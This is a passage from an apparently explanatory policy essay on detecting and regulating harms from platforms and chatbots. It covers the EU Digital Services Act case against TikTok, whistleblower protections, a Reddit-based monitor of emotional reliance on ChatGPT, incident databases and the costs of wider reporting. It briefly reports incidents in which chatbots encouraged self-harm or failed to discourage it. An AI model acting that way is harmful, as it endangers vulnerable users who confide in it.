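The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, with the strictest rules for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these large services must assess the risks that arise from their design and use, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and take steps to reduce them. These duties apply even if nothing has malfunctioned and no particular event has happened. The law therefore covers video feeds like the one that led the hypothetical 15-year-old to injure herself, even though the AI Act's reporting duty does not cover them.

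The platform writes the assessment, so its idea of success can still influence the result. But an independent auditor reviews its compliance every year, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to request internal data. The European Commission can also investigate the platform and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

In February 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. In the Commission's view, TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how much time minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. A product manager could take the same figures as evidence that the app is popular. The case shows an outsider applying a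 different failure criterion to a firm's engagement data.

TikTok rejected the finding, which came two years after the Commission opened its investigation, enough time for a firm to release many new versions of a recommender. The platform also chooses and pays its auditor, who may not want to lose a client. It is less clear how far the law covers a private conversation with a chatbot, since its rules for platforms concern services that spread users' content to the public.

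### Employees who go outside

An employee who gives documents to a regulator or journalist bypasses the firm's decisions on classification, escalation and disclosure. But this works only if someone inside has noticed the harm. Haugen could copy research on MSI because Facebook had employed people to do it. If a company measures only engagement, its employees may suspect harm without having evidence of it.

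Bommasani and colleagues found that whistleblower protections in many sectors focus on violations of the law, so an employee who warned that a legal product was making its heaviest users more dependent might have no protection. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier AI developers who warn of catastrophic risks, but a chatbot making a million people slightly lonelier would not count as one.

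Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider protecting a wider range of good-faith reports. They also raise the question of contractors, who may have seen more harmful conversations than any permanent employee. Wider protection would cost companies more, since they might need additional reporting channels. It would also lead to some mistaken accusations, because an employee who sees one alarming conversation may not know how unusual it is.

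### Measuring from outside

Researchers can look for signs of harm in what users write about a product. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) covers 137,154 posts made to a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the three years from December 2022. The researchers used software that finds recurring themes without being given a list of topics. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and feeling attached to it began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

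Such a pattern is easy to find in hindsight, so the researchers tested whether a monitor could have found it at the time. The monitor compared each new day's posts with earlier ones and raised an alert when there was strong evidence that a theme's frequency had grown by more than 5%. They set it so that the chance of any false alarm was at most 10%, however long it ran. The first alert about therapy came on 29 October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew HH.

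The monitor needed no cooperation from OpenAI and didn't use the company's metrics. But its success depended on how well the software described the posts. When it used themes learned from the forum's first months, it never raised an alert about therapy. The researchers also chose the therapy theme by hand, when they already knew it had become important. Someone watching in 2024 would have had to pick it out from dozens of others.

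The larger limitation is that the monitor detected emotional use rather than harm. About 20% of the posts about therapy also described ChatGPT's positive effects on the writer's life, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Reddit users are not typical of ChatGPT users, and the study does not claim that GPT-4o caused the change. An alert in October 2024 would have justified surveying people who used ChatGPT for therapy, but not calling the model a failure.

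Public feedback can also push a company the wrong way. In the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, 1,332 posts complained about the change, and at least 30.5% of them involved emotional engagement. An industry estimate put such conversations at only about 2% of ChatGPT use. Many of these people wanted the old model back. Some may have lost something that helped them, and others something they depended on too much, but a company cannot tell which from a count of complaints.

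Public incident databases are another outside source, but their totals can change for reasons unrelated to harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of conversations covered by those entries rose from two for 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

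Almost all of that increase seems to come from three entries that each describe many cases, and one of those entries relies on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The figures show how much outsiders still depend on what companies choose to publish, and they are not evidence that chatbots became thousands of times more dangerous in a year.

### Objections to wider reporting

A system that records harm whether or not the product failed could produce far too many reports. If 0.07% of ChatGPT's 910 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI's estimate implies, the company would have to report about 640,000 people every week, regardless of whether ChatGPT had made them ill. Bommasani and colleagues warn that overly broad criteria in other fields have made useful reports hard to find among the rest, and they recommend starting with a narrow set of harms.

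The number of reports is manageable if regulators ask for individual reports only of rare and severe events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, and for rates of everything else. A company could report each month what share of its users showed signs of severe distress and how that share differed between light and heavy users. Companies would still need a common method of measurement, or those with poor detectors would again look safest.

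A harder problem is that an event that follows the use of a product is weak evidence that the product caused it. Suppose 100 million Americans use a chatbot and die by suicide at about the national rate of 14 per 100,000 each year. About 14,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it increased the rate by 1%, another 140 would die, and no one could tell from individual reports which deaths it had caused, or even that the rate had risen.

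A/B tests provide much better evidence, and AI companies already run them. A regulator could require companies to include a short survey on loneliness or sleep in a sample of these tests and publish the results. Loneliness is common enough that the surveys would need far fewer people than the 1.2 million per arm needed to detect a small rise in a very rare harm. Companies would still choose which changes to test, but they would have to measure loneliness or sleep as well as user behavior.

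More reporting also means more surveillance. A company has to scan users' conversations to count the ones about suicide, and people may stop confiding in a chatbot if they think a regulator will read what they write. SB 243 addresses part of this problem by keeping names and other identifying information out of the reports. But the operator still has to examine the conversations, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that researchers have shown supposedly anonymous data can sometimes be traced back to individuals. Surveys of volunteers are less intrusive, but the people worst affected may not answer them.

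Some critics would leave these harms to product liability and consumer protection law. Incident reporting suits events that have a date and a cause, whereas a court can decide that a product's ordinary design is unreasonably dangerous. A court can also order a company to compensate victims and hand over documents, and the recent cases against Meta show that lawsuits can change a product. If the aim is to make a company pay for a harm it profits from, liability is better suited than incident reporting.

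But lawsuits usually come years after the harm and require a victim who suspects the product and can either afford to sue or find a lawyer willing to take the case. Many end in private settlements, which the trade groups that opposed SB 243 complained are encouraged by letting individuals sue. Lawsuits also work badly when the harm to each person is small, because few people would sue over an hour's lost sleep. Plaintiffs in larger cases need to show how often a product hurts people, and without outside counts or surveys they have to rely on whatever the company recorded.
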